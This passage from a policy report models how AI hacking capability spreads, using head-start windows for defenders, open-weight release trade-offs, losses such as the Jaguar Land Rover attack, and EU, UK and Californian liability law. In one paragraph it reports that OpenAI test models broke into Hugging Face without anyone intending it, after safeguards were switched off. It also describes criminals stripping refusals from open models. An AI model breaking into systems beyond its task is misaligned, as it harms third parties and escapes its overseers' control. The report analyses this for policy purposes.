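Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out common shocks, meaning events that change several rates at once, and groups learning from each other's success. The most important shock is probably an open-weight release, because it reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Suppose the defenders in the example have no lawful route except the rival's release, with its rate of 1.0. Defenders can then never get a substitute first, because the same release also supplies attackers. Half the time attackers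 get one earlier through theft or distillation, and half the time both groups get the model together. If the two groups' waits were independent, defenders would be first a third of the time.

The constant rate is another simplification. A rate of 2 a year implies a 15 per cent chance of a substitute in the first month, when a rival has hardly had time to react, and no higher a chance in the sixth month, when a rival may be about to publish. Commey suggests using a formula in which the rate can change over time.

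### Why a measured lag is not a waiting time

The waiting time in the formula depends on the group and its purpose, so the measured lag of four to seven months can't simply be used in its place. AISI measured that lag from one model's release to another's. An attacker with a stolen login doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model. A hospital may have to wait long after one is released, until it can afford the chips and find staff to run it.

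Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, eleven days after it began offering the model as a service, but few organisations could run it that day. Commey therefore proposes recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when the service opened, when the weights were published, and when each kind of user first put it to real use.

Whether a model is an adequate substitute depends as much on the purpose as on the user. A model may be adequate for finding flaws but poor at breaking into a network unaided. K3 might have ended the wait for an attacker who wanted to break into a weakly defended network, but not for one who wanted to build browser exploits.

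A lag also measures the past. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries competing in AI, separates "calendar lag" from "catch-up time". Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. If the leader has been gaining three points a month and is twelve points ahead, the calendar lag is four months. The catch-up time is six months if the follower gains two points a month, and three months if it gains four. Testers usually publish something like the calendar lag, but defenders planning for today's strongest model need the catch-up time.

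### The chance of a real head start

Commey gives chosen defenders a deployment rate *μ*, so that they take 1/*μ* years on average to find flaws with the model, fix them and install the fixes. With a private window of *τ* years, the defender gets a real head start if it finishes before the window closes and before attackers have a substitute. The probability is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*).

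The fraction on the left is the chance that the defender beats the attackers if the window never closes. The part in brackets reduces that chance to account for the window closing.

If the attackers' rate is 2 a year and the window is six months, a defender who needs about five months on average (*μ* = 2.5) has a 50 per cent chance of a head start, and one who needs two years (*μ* = 0.5) has a 14 per cent chance. The following results come from changing one parameter at a time.

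| Change to the example | Defender who needs about five months | Defender who needs two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 14% |
| Window of a year instead of six months | 55% | 18% |
| Distillation route closed, so attackers' rate is 1.2 | 57% | 17% |
| Defender works twice as fast | 69% | 26% |

In this example, faster deployment helps both defenders more than a longer window or a closed route does. Commey gives a starker case, where attackers get a substitute at a rate of 4 a year and the defender needs two years to deploy. A one-year window gives the defender an 11 per cent chance of a head start, and an endless window gives barely more, because attackers nearly always get their substitute first. The length of a window is therefore poor evidence of how much protection it gives.

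The formula leaves out some things that would lower the chance, such as fixes that don't work and chosen defenders who leak the model. It also leaves out the benefit of late fixes. Someone who installs the last fix a month after attackers get a substitute has no head start, but is better protected from then on. For a flaw in an unsupported product, which nobody will fix, the chance of deploying a fix is zero however long the window is.

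An "average defender" can also be misleading. If half the defenders wait about five months and half wait two years, 32 per cent of them on average get a head start. The formula gives only 22 per cent for a single defender with the average wait of 14 months. Neither figure shows that defenders in the faster half are more than three times as likely to get one as those in the slower half. Attackers vary just as much. Zhang describes them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can wait. Commey combines all six into two classes of attacker.

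### When withholding delays defenders more than attackers

In the simplest version of the model, publishing the weights gives everybody the capability at once, so withholding them delays each group by the average time it takes to get the capability another way. Attackers with a rate of 2 wait six months on average, and defenders with Commey's rate of 0.70 wait 17. Withholding delays defenders more on average exactly when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey proves that the same condition applies when early months count for more than later ones. The condition is plausible, since a criminal can use stolen logins and false accounts while a hospital has to obey the law.

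Whether the vendor should publish depends on how much publication adds for each group by some later date. If the model is worth *q* to a group, publication adds *q*e^−*λt* on average after *t* years, because the group might have had a substitute by then anyway. With *q* equal to 1 for every group, publication adds 0.14 for the sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for the defenders after one year. It adds nearly 1.0 for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route. Publication is worthwhile only if the defenders' 0.50 prevents more harm than the two groups of attackers cause with their gains, by enough to make up for the fact that nobody can recall the copies.

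Commey also gives cases in which publication favours sophisticated attackers. If defenders are quicker, with a rate of 1.5 against the attackers' 0.2, publication adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders after a year. Publication can also favour attackers who are quicker, if they get more out of the model. If their rate is 2 against the defenders' 0.5, and the model is worth five times as much to them, publication adds 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders.

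Keeping a vendor's model private makes no difference to an attacker who already has a substitute, so the case for doing so has to rest on preventing casual misuse and permanent losses. Attackers who can run GLM-5.3 now have a rough substitute for Mythos Preview in building exploits, but not in attacking the best-defended networks.

### The speed at which publication wins

In a simplified version of the model, faster attackers always strengthen the case for publication, because withholding delays them less. There may then be one threshold rate, *λ\**, below which control is better and above which publication is. Commey derives

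*λ\** = *ρθ*/(1 − *θ*).

Here *ρ* is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one. *θ* is the advantage control would have if attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the start.

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and *θ* = 0.8, the threshold is 1.4 a year, or an average wait of about nine months. The attackers in the example have a rate of 2 a year, so publication would be better. Closing the distillation route lowers their rate to 1.2, which adds four months to the average wait and makes control better.

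But the threshold depends heavily on *θ*, rising from 0.35 a year when *θ* is 0.5 to 3.15 when *θ* is 0.9, and nobody knows which value is closer to the truth. If *θ* is 1 or more, control is better however fast attackers are, and if it is zero or less, publication is always better. *θ* is higher when casual misuse is very damaging. Commey also shows that the threshold usually falls when many independent defenders produce more protection than a few selected ones could.

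### What the best policy depends on

In the full model, harm depends on the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, and a large gap does disproportionately more damage than a small one. In Commey's baseline under controlled access, yearly harm (in arbitrary units, before adding casual misuse) is 0.46 when neither side has the capability, 0.49 when both have it, 0.12 when only defenders do and 1.24 when only attackers do. Most of the extra harm thus comes from the period when attackers have the capability and defenders don't.

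Defenders also achieve more when more of them take part. Commey sets their reach at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 when the vendor chooses the defenders and 1.0 after open release. The four policies then get these scores, where the least negative is best.

| Policy | Score with baseline inputs | Best in this share of the reference settings | Best in this share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
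| Chosen defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31% | 24% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 44% | 33% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18% | 32% |
| Open weights with almost no restrictions | −1.955 | 7% | 11% |

For the middle column, Commey varied 13 inputs together and recorded which policy won at each of 2,048 combinations. The last column repeats this with wider ranges for every input. With narrower ranges, controlled access won in only 8 per cent of combinations. The percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose, not probabilities that a policy is right, and changing the ranges quadrupled the share for controlled access.

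The option that does best changes with individual inputs in ways that make sense. Controlled access does best in 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least casual misuse and 38 per cent of those with the most. Its share falls from 25 to 13 per cent as attackers find substitutes more quickly. The share for publication with safeguards rises from 27 to 60 per cent as wide participation becomes more productive.

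In the baseline, little of the result comes from hacking. Total harm, including casual misuse, is almost the same under controlled access (1.69) and immediate release with safeguards (1.70). Release loses a further 0.38 because nobody can recall the copies, but gains 0.74 more than controlled access from assumed benefits such as privacy, competition and local control. Without those benefits, controlled access would score higher. Commey likewise found that the benefits affected the ranking at least as much as the attackers' speed did.

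The baseline may also make attackers too slow, since their average wait is about 13 months. Using the example's rate of 2 a year in the same formulas lowers the score for controlled access to −1.66. Immediate release with safeguards, still at −1.11, then scores slightly better than a six-month window, at −1.14. If the other benefits of release were given no value, the score for immediate release would fall to −1.85, and controlled access would score best even against these faster attackers.

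Close results like this are common where the window wins. Of its 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01. The best window in the baseline is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation, because the search stopped at two years. The baseline assumes that defenders can use published weights as soon as attackers can. In a separate test with delays after publication, immediate release with safeguards beat the window only if defenders got the model working sooner than sophisticated attackers.

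In Commey's baseline, safeguards reduce total harm even though a skilled attacker can remove them. Commey assumes that they deter 62 per cent of casual misuse and make defenders 13 per cent less effective. Harm from casual misuse then falls from 0.62 to 0.24 a year, while other harm rises from 0.28 to 0.36. Filters that block defenders as often as they blocked Hugging Face's investigators could instead increase total harm.

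### Release as a game

Commey treats the defenders' deployment rate as fixed and doesn't model the work behind it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models that work as a game. The vendor first decides how many weeks defenders will have the new model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then each take one action a week as they compete over one to three flaws.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, after which 11 per cent of machines install it each week. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the fix and work backwards from it. Each step except shipping has a weekly chance of success. GPT-5.1 estimated these chances from published test results while playing five kinds of security expert.

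With Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31 per cent chance each week of finding a flaw, and then a 26 per cent chance each week of building the exploit. Together these steps take about seven weeks on average. The defender needs about ten weeks to complete three steps, with weekly chances of success of 31, 31 and 37 per cent, and then spend a week shipping the fix. If both sides have the model, the attacker finishes about three weeks earlier. An attacker who still has Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly twelve weeks, so the defender ships first.

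Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides' models matters more than how good the models are. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's result barely changed, from −13.8 to −13.2, and the attacker struck more often. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When they repeated the calculation for four successive model releases with randomly varied inputs, some head start was better than none in 80 to 95 per cent of cases.

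The 24-week figure deserves less weight than the general result. There is no public figure for what a delay costs a vendor, so the game uses an assumed value from the range in which a limited head start is best. With one flaw instead of two, the best window was only 12 weeks. The game also assumes that the attacker has only the older model until the vendor releases the new one, which leaves out models from rival developers. A 24-week window starting in April 2026 would have ended in late September, but GLM-5.3 came out in August.

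The game also makes simplifications that partly offset each other. The attacker cares only about doing damage, not about its own costs, which probably exaggerates the harm. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can do, and this tends to understate the harm.

### The older problem of disclosing flaws

Economists studied a similar question before AI models could find software flaws. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) asked how long a public body should keep a newly reported flaw secret while the software's maker writes a fix. Publishing too early exposes users before a fix exists. Without a deadline, the maker has less reason to hurry, and attackers may find the flaw themselves. They concluded that the best policy is to keep the flaw secret for a limited period.

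The defender-first window has the same structure, except that attackers are searching for a substitute instead of the flaw. But in the older model the deadline changes how fast the maker works, whereas in Commey's model the deployment rate stays the same however long the window is. Suppose a three-month window makes the slow defender work twice as fast, at *μ* = 1. Against attackers with a rate of 2, its chance of a head start is 18 per cent, compared with 14 per cent when it had six months and worked at its original speed. A shorter window could thus protect more people, but only where the delay comes from low priority and not from a lack of staff.

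### Falling cost

Another group of models starts from the price of computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses an AI model's performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money its developer spends on computing for training. The function *f* improves every year as chips get cheaper and training methods need less computing. A given performance therefore costs less to reach (the access effect), and a given sum buys better performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

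By some estimates, AI chips give twice as much computing per dollar about every two years, and image-recognition methods need half as much computing every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given level of performance about 3.6-fold each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a similar figure, fourfold a year, which would cut the cost of a billion-dollar computing job to about a quarter of a million dollars after six years. Larger models may need more computing, so the real fall could be slower.

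If training costs fall 3.6-fold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train will take more than three and a half years to fall to $1 million. Small groups that had to train their own models would therefore wait for years, while open-weight substitutes have been appearing within months. Pilz and colleagues left releases and theft out of their basic model and treated them as ways around the cost barrier. For the spread of hacking ability in 2026, releases and theft matter more than falling training costs.

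As costs fall, more developers could publish a substitute. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3, a frontier model in 2020. If ten capable developers each publish substitutes at a rate of 0.1 a year, their combined rate is 1.0 a year, and twenty developers would double it to 2.0. Commey's model keeps its rates constant, so it probably understates how fast substitutes for today's capabilities will appear in later years.

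*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models people as comparing what a capability is worth to them with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more of them want it, and a government trying to stop them has more people to watch. Controls that raise the cost, such as limits on chip exports, therefore work for a limited time. They have the most effect on people for whom the capability is barely worth its price, and much less on a state that would pay almost anything.

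Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why this complicates rules about hacking. A rule about the strongest models of the day applies to a few companies with huge computing centres, but a rule against a fixed level of hacking skill applies to more people every year, eventually including people with a good gaming computer. Toner calls the time before a capability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare, since they can't extend it indefinitely.

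The performance effect helps defenders somewhat, because whoever spends most will usually have a better model than the attackers and can use it to find flaws first. This works for software whose makers fix the flaws they find, but it doesn't protect systems whose owners keep the default password.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that are needed for a real decision but that nobody has measured. Some evidence exists on each, but none of it could be used directly in the formulas.

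| Quantity | Nearest evidence | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Time for sophisticated attackers to get a substitute by any route | AISI's lag of four to seven months | Leaves out theft, distillation and resold access |
| Time and cost for different defenders to get one and use it lawfully | Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 | One company, whose business is hosting such models |
| Time from access to working protection | Flaws that the Glasswing firms published and fixed | No record of whether users installed the fixes |
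| Number of attackers who act only because a model is easy to get, and the harm they do | The FBI's reports of novices using Artex | No count of those who would have attacked anyway |
| Extra protection from wide participation, and the cost of turning a model's ability into defence compared with attack | Outside researchers' move to other firms' code | Counts reports of flaws, not attacks prevented |
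| How often vendors' filters block lawful defence, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender | The blocked investigation at Hugging Face | A single case |

Vendors could measure two of these fairly easily. A vendor that gives a model to chosen defenders could ask each one when it installed its fixes, and calculate a deployment rate from the answers. It could also count the requests from verified security teams that its filters refuse, and record how long it takes to grant exceptions.

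The attackers' rate will be harder to measure, because a thief or a spy agency won't announce the date and few substitutes are publicly known. If researchers knew of three waits averaging five months, the true average could still be anywhere from about two months to two years, even assuming a constant rate. For a defender who needs about five months, the chance of a head start in a six-month window could then be anywhere from about 30 to 65 per cent.

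## Who bears the losses, and who can be held responsible?

Most of the losses from AI-assisted hacking are likely to fall on people who had no dealings with the model's vendor, such as a hacked company's suppliers, a hospital's patients and customers whose records a business failed to protect. Few of them can expect compensation, because the attacker is usually beyond the reach of the courts and the laws that bind AI developers mostly let a regulator fine the developer without giving victims a right to sue.

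The losses so far are harder to estimate, because records of attacks rarely separate what AI contributed from what the attackers would have done without it.

### What Britain has counted

The NCSC's latest annual review says the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro. The previous review had counted 204 nationally significant incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026). Nationally significant incidents fell by about 60 per cent while AI models were getting much better at hacking.

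The NCSC's figures count against any claim that AI had already made serious attacks more common by the summer, although the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, and its year ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks it saw from September. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) adds that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks made a new class of attack possible.

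The NCSC estimates that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to an AP report carried by Boston 25 News. That total covers every kind of attack, with no separate figure for those that used AI.

### What one attack cost

The recent case with the best-measured losses is the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, which hackers forced to stop production for about five weeks from the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates the severity of large cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. More than 5,000 organisations lost money.

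The centre calculated that each idle week cost JLR's British factories £108 million in fixed costs and lost profit, or about £540 million over five weeks. It then assumed a steady recovery until early January 2026, which would have cost the company nearly £700 million more. That leaves at most about £700 million of the total for suppliers, dealers and the rebuilding of JLR's computer systems.

The real loss may have been smaller. *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit to UK economy* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that production was back to normal by mid-November. On the centre's own assumptions, the faster recovery reduces JLR's loss by about £400 million and also reduces its suppliers' losses.

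The hackers broke into one company, JLR, but the losses spread down its supply chain. JLR has nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands more below them. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a personally guaranteed loan. The government guaranteed a loan of about $2 billion to help JLR support its suppliers, which put some of the risk on the public.

There is no public evidence that AI played a part. People familiar with the investigation told Goldman and colleagues that a Russian group exploited flaws in ageing technology and then used a new kind of ransomware. Neither their account nor the centre's mentions AI. The hackers may still have used it, but the case is better evidence of the losses a successful attack causes than of what AI adds to one.

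### Organisations that cannot keep up

JLR could call on the FBI, the NCSC and several security companies within days, but most victims have far less help. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. It cites a UK government survey in which 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used a login check besides the password, and 19 per cent had given staff security training in the past year.

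Murphy and Stone argue that such firms have mostly escaped attack because attacks took skilled people's time, and there were many more vulnerable firms than skilled attackers. A rational attacker would attempt an attack only when the expected payoff exceeded the cost, or *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the attacker can extract from the victim and *c* is the cost of the attempt.

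Suppose an attempt takes $2,000 worth of a skilled person's time and works one time in ten. Only victims who would yield more than $20,000 are worth attacking. If an AI agent makes the same attempt for $50, the threshold drops to $500, and many small firms become worthwhile targets. Murphy and Stone also expect the number of attackers to grow because people without technical training will be able to attack. They expect the same effect from culprits becoming harder to identify, since a machine will have written the code and the timing of the activity will no longer reflect a person's working hours.

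The example probably exaggerates how far the threshold falls. An attacker still has to negotiate with each victim and launder the money, which AI may not make much cheaper. If those steps cost $1,000 for every victim who pays, the threshold falls from $21,000 to $1,500. Many small firms would still become targets, but not the very smallest.

AI also helps defenders, and some theory suggests that they benefit most when spending is high. An attacker needs only one flaw the defender has missed, but any fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can in principle find them all. Murphy and Stone accept this for companies like Google, but object that it hardly applies to a firm that won't search at all, or that takes months to install a fix somebody else has written. According to techUK, the NCSC similarly expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from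 AI in defence, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets.

Murphy and Stone made their prediction in August 2025. In autumn 2026 the NCSC found cheap agents trying weak passwords and careless settings, which fits the prediction well. But the British figures don't break victims down by size, so they can't show whether attackers have moved on to smaller firms.

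Large companies also fall behind on security fixes. In March 2017 the American credit agency Equifax missed one old system when it installed a critical fix. Attackers, whom Murphy and Stone describe as Chinese state actors, got in two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice them. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its fixes and keep a proper list of its machines, and it had done neither.

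### Who else pays

In an AI-assisted campaign, attackers have already used Artex to take the information of roughly 67,000 South Koreans. These customers had chosen their bank or lender but had no say in how it defended its systems.

Public bodies are in a similar position, though the damage to them is less well documented. CISA and the FBI have not said what the autumn's automated attacks on American public bodies and health care cost. WannaCry still better shows how hospitals suffer, mainly through cancelled appointments, whose harm no estimate in pounds fully captures. Government software also appears to be exposed. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a British pilot project that used frontier AI to search government code found hundreds of potential problems.

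Owners of unsupported equipment have already suffered some losses, and more are expected. The attackers at JLR exploited weaknesses in ageing software and hardware. The company rebuilt an old but critical server after a hacker's post in June 2025 suggested that somebody was inside its network, but by then the Russian group was already there. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI against known flaws in the old technology of Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed to recent attacks on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets as a sign of how easily hostile actors can reach civilian equipment.

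Nobody has a reliable count of such machines, partly because, as Equifax's failure suggests, organisations can't report software they have forgotten they run. Survey estimates will therefore tend to be too low, and scans of the internet will miss equipment on private networks.

The backlog of AI-found flaws that had built up by May shows that volunteers who maintain shared software are already losing time. In late October, governments and companies hurried to install updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language used by about 70 per cent of the world's websites. The discovery probably prevented attacks, but it also created urgent work for many people who had not planned for it.

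States without access to the best models mostly face a risk of loss. Woodward and Rogoyski count government users in allied countries among those who lost access to Anthropic's models without warning in June, but they don't report any successful attack as a result.

It is harder to say how much of the loss insurers bear, because little has been published about what AI-assisted attacks have cost them. Their main worry should be many claims at once. An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a claim, can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If half the clients use the same product and attackers use a model to find a way into it, thousands may claim in the same month. The insurer would then have to hold much more money in reserve, or pass the cost back to its clients by raising prices or limiting cover.

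Insurance may also not pay out when a state was involved in the attack. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude losses from the most serious state-backed attacks. In the JLR case, investigators were still trying to determine in June 2026 whether the Kremlin had directed the hackers or tolerated them. A victim with such a policy might have to wait for investigators to settle that question, which they might never do.

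### How much of the harm a developer bears

An AI developer deciding how to release a model will weigh its own profits and risks, and most of the people described above don't enter that calculation. Commey expresses this as

*U* = *π* − *χJ*.

Here *U* is what the developer tries to maximise, *π* is its profit from a way of releasing the model, *J* is the total harm from that release, and *χ* is the share of the harm the developer bears through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or a damaged reputation. The developer would treat a clinic's loss as its own if *χ* were 1, but will accept a great deal of harm to others for a small profit if *χ* is close to zero.

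For example, suppose each week of delay before a general release costs a vendor $3 million in sales and gives defenders time to prevent some harm. The first week prevents $40 million of harm, the second $20 million, the third $10 million, halving each time. A vendor that bore all the harm would wait four weeks, because the fourth still prevents $5 million and the fifth only $2.5 million. A vendor that bore a tenth of it would wait one week, because the second would spare it only $2 million. It would save $9 million in sales by skipping the other three weeks, and other people would lose $31.5 million.

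Landolt and colleagues reach the same conclusion about head starts for defenders, which can be shorter than is best for society because the vendor also counts its own cost of delay.

By the same reasoning, a developer can also be too cautious. In Commey's formula, the developer counts its profit but not the benefits others get from a model, such as a hospital's ability to search its own systems. A vendor that earns money by selling access may therefore keep its weights private even when publishing them would do more good than harm. So we can't tell from a gap between private and public interests alone whether a given model should be more open or less.

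Developers also bear different shares of the losses. Attacks run through a vendor's own service leave records that can lead back to the vendor, and Anthropic lost 18 days of sales under the June order because of a single weakness in its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't trace misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). If nobody can tell which model an attacker used, its developer will bear little of the harm. A thief who publishes stolen weights bears almost none of it.

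Liability law can raise *χ* only for companies that a court or regulator can reach. If it makes closed American and European models more expensive or more restricted, some attackers will switch to models from developers outside its reach, which would leave their victims no better off.

### Whom a victim can pursue

Suppose criminals download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it on rented chips. They use it to break into a small French clinic through a router whose maker stopped issuing fixes in 2024, then lock the clinic's records and publish its patients' files.

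The attackers are clearly guilty, but the clinic has to find them before it can recover anything from them. A different group of hackers at first claimed the attack on JLR, and even with several governments and security companies involved, JLR learned who was responsible only because Microsoft had been tracking the Russian group. A clinic will rarely get such help. Murphy and Stone note that extradition treaties and the reach of American prosecutors mean an attacker abroad isn't always safe, but prosecution seldom pays for a victim's losses.

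Using an AI agent doesn't excuse the person who sent it, but it may complicate the case if the agent chose a target that nobody had picked. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) describes the need to show criminal intent as a hurdle when an AI system causes a criminal act. OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI had meant them to. Much of the press said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski consider that description unhelpful because it moves responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Hugging Face could at least find out who had run the models, which the clinic can't do.

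If the model was a distilled copy of a closed one, the original vendor may have a claim against the copier for breaking its terms of service. The clinic isn't a party to that contract, so it can't sue under it. The copying also didn't directly cause the break-in.

The company that rented out the chips probably isn't liable unless it knew what its customer was doing. European rules on online intermediaries generally protect a service that only stores or carries other people's material, as long as it acts once it learns of something illegal. It is less clear whether those rules protect a company that runs the model itself and sends back the answers. Such a company sees the requests and can refuse them, so a court might expect more of it. A website that only offers the weights for download is in a stronger position, because the weights aren't illegal.

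The responsibility of the model's developer is the most disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. The clinic would have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss. The developer could reply that the criminals had removed its safeguards, and that any of several other models would have got through an old router just as easily.

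The second reply may well be true, but every developer can make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large increase even if each looks acceptable on its own. Courts find it harder to assign responsibility when ten defendants each made a small difference than when one made a large difference.

That leaves the router's maker and the clinic. Patients may find the clinic the easiest party to pursue, because European data protection law lets people claim compensation from an organisation that failed to protect their data. The clinic would be paying for a crime of which it was also a victim. This may be fair if it ignored basic precautions, but it does little for the patients if the clinic goes bankrupt. Equifax, a much richer defendant, paid at least $380 million to compensate its users, or about $2.57 for each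 person whose records the attackers took.

### What four laws require

The rules on AI developers and software makers are new, and parts of them haven't started.

| Law | Start | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Reduce large-scale risks, protect the model, report serious incidents |
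| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Makers of software and connected devices | Report exploited flaws, provide security updates |
| EU revised Product Liability Directive | Products first sold after 9 December 2026 | Makers, importers and some sellers | Compensate individuals for harm from defective products, even without fault |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents; the largest companies also publish a safety framework |

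**The AI Act** is the only one of the four that requires a developer to reduce the risk of hacking by other people. Its rules for the largest models cover "cyber offence" along with other large-scale harms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) adds that the risk can depend on whether a model's safeguards can be removed and how the developer releases it. Publishing the weights for free doesn't exempt these models. The developer must also protect them against theft.

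The Act can do much less once a copy is out. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, can demand documents, order corrections and fine a company, but it can't retrieve weights from people's computers. An open-weight developer must report serious incidents but may never learn of them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A distilled model could have similar abilities with less training computation, and the Commission would then have to designate it separately. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model usually takes on the developer's duties only if the change used more than a third of the original training computation. The criminals who stripped out the refusals would have used a tiny fraction of that.

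It is too early to judge how firmly Brussels will use its powers. The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, asking about security and about how developers monitor their models after release, but didn't name the companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. It mentions no Chinese developer, though the strongest open-weight models come from China.

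**The Cyber Resilience Act** matters more for the router. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers to issue security updates for a support period, normally at least five years, and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The update duty applies to products sold from December 2027 and to older products that their makers substantially change after that date. The reporting duty already covers older products, so the maker of the clinic's router may have to report that criminals are using a flaw in it but not have to fix it. The main duties don't cover software that volunteers write outside any commercial activity.

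**The Product Liability Directive** is the one that could get victims compensated. It treats software as a product, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains two changes: a maker can be liable for failing to provide a necessary safety update, and it can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

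Only individuals can claim under the new rules, so the clinic, JLR and JLR's suppliers would get nothing. Patients could claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for the loss of the clinic's records, because the clinic used them for its work. The old router falls under the previous rules in any case. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. This might make a maker hesitate to issue a late fix, although a small repair seems unlikely to count as substantial.

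The directive might also apply to AI models, but nobody has tested how. A developer could be liable for a model that is less safe than people are entitled to expect, but a court would have to decide whether weak refusals make a model defective towards somebody who never used it. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says that anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. This might cover people who remove the refusals from open models and publish the results, but many of them are anonymous and charge nothing, and the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

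The Product Liability Directive also takes effect through national laws, and by June 2026 only Hungary had passed one. About a third of member states had published drafts, some of which differed in ways that could affect victims. The EU had planned another law to make it easier to claim for harm caused by AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. When the directive doesn't cover a claim against an AI developer, the claim therefore depends mostly on each country's ordinary law.

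California's **SB 53**, as signed in September 2025, is mainly a transparency law. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. Developers above the law's computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A company therefore would not have to report a stolen model under this law until somebody was hurt, and even then it might not be able to tell that its model was involved.

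The law counts damage as catastrophic if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. JLR's stoppage cost more than $1 billion, but most of that was lost production, which might not qualify as damage to property. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, and victims can't use the law to sue the developer.

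Britain hasn't decided who should be held responsible. In October 2026 its Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed extending strict product liability to software and AI. The commission's consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish its final report late that year. The government will separately consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to techUK. Any change in the law would come later still, probably after the date by which the NCSC expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra.

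## What still helps once a capability cannot be recalled?

Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Vendors and governments can still delay the next one, which gives defenders time to fix flaws. Ordinary security work protects people whichever model an attacker has. It has the best evidence behind it, but it depends on thousands of organisations doing jobs they have put off for years.

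### Making copies harder to get

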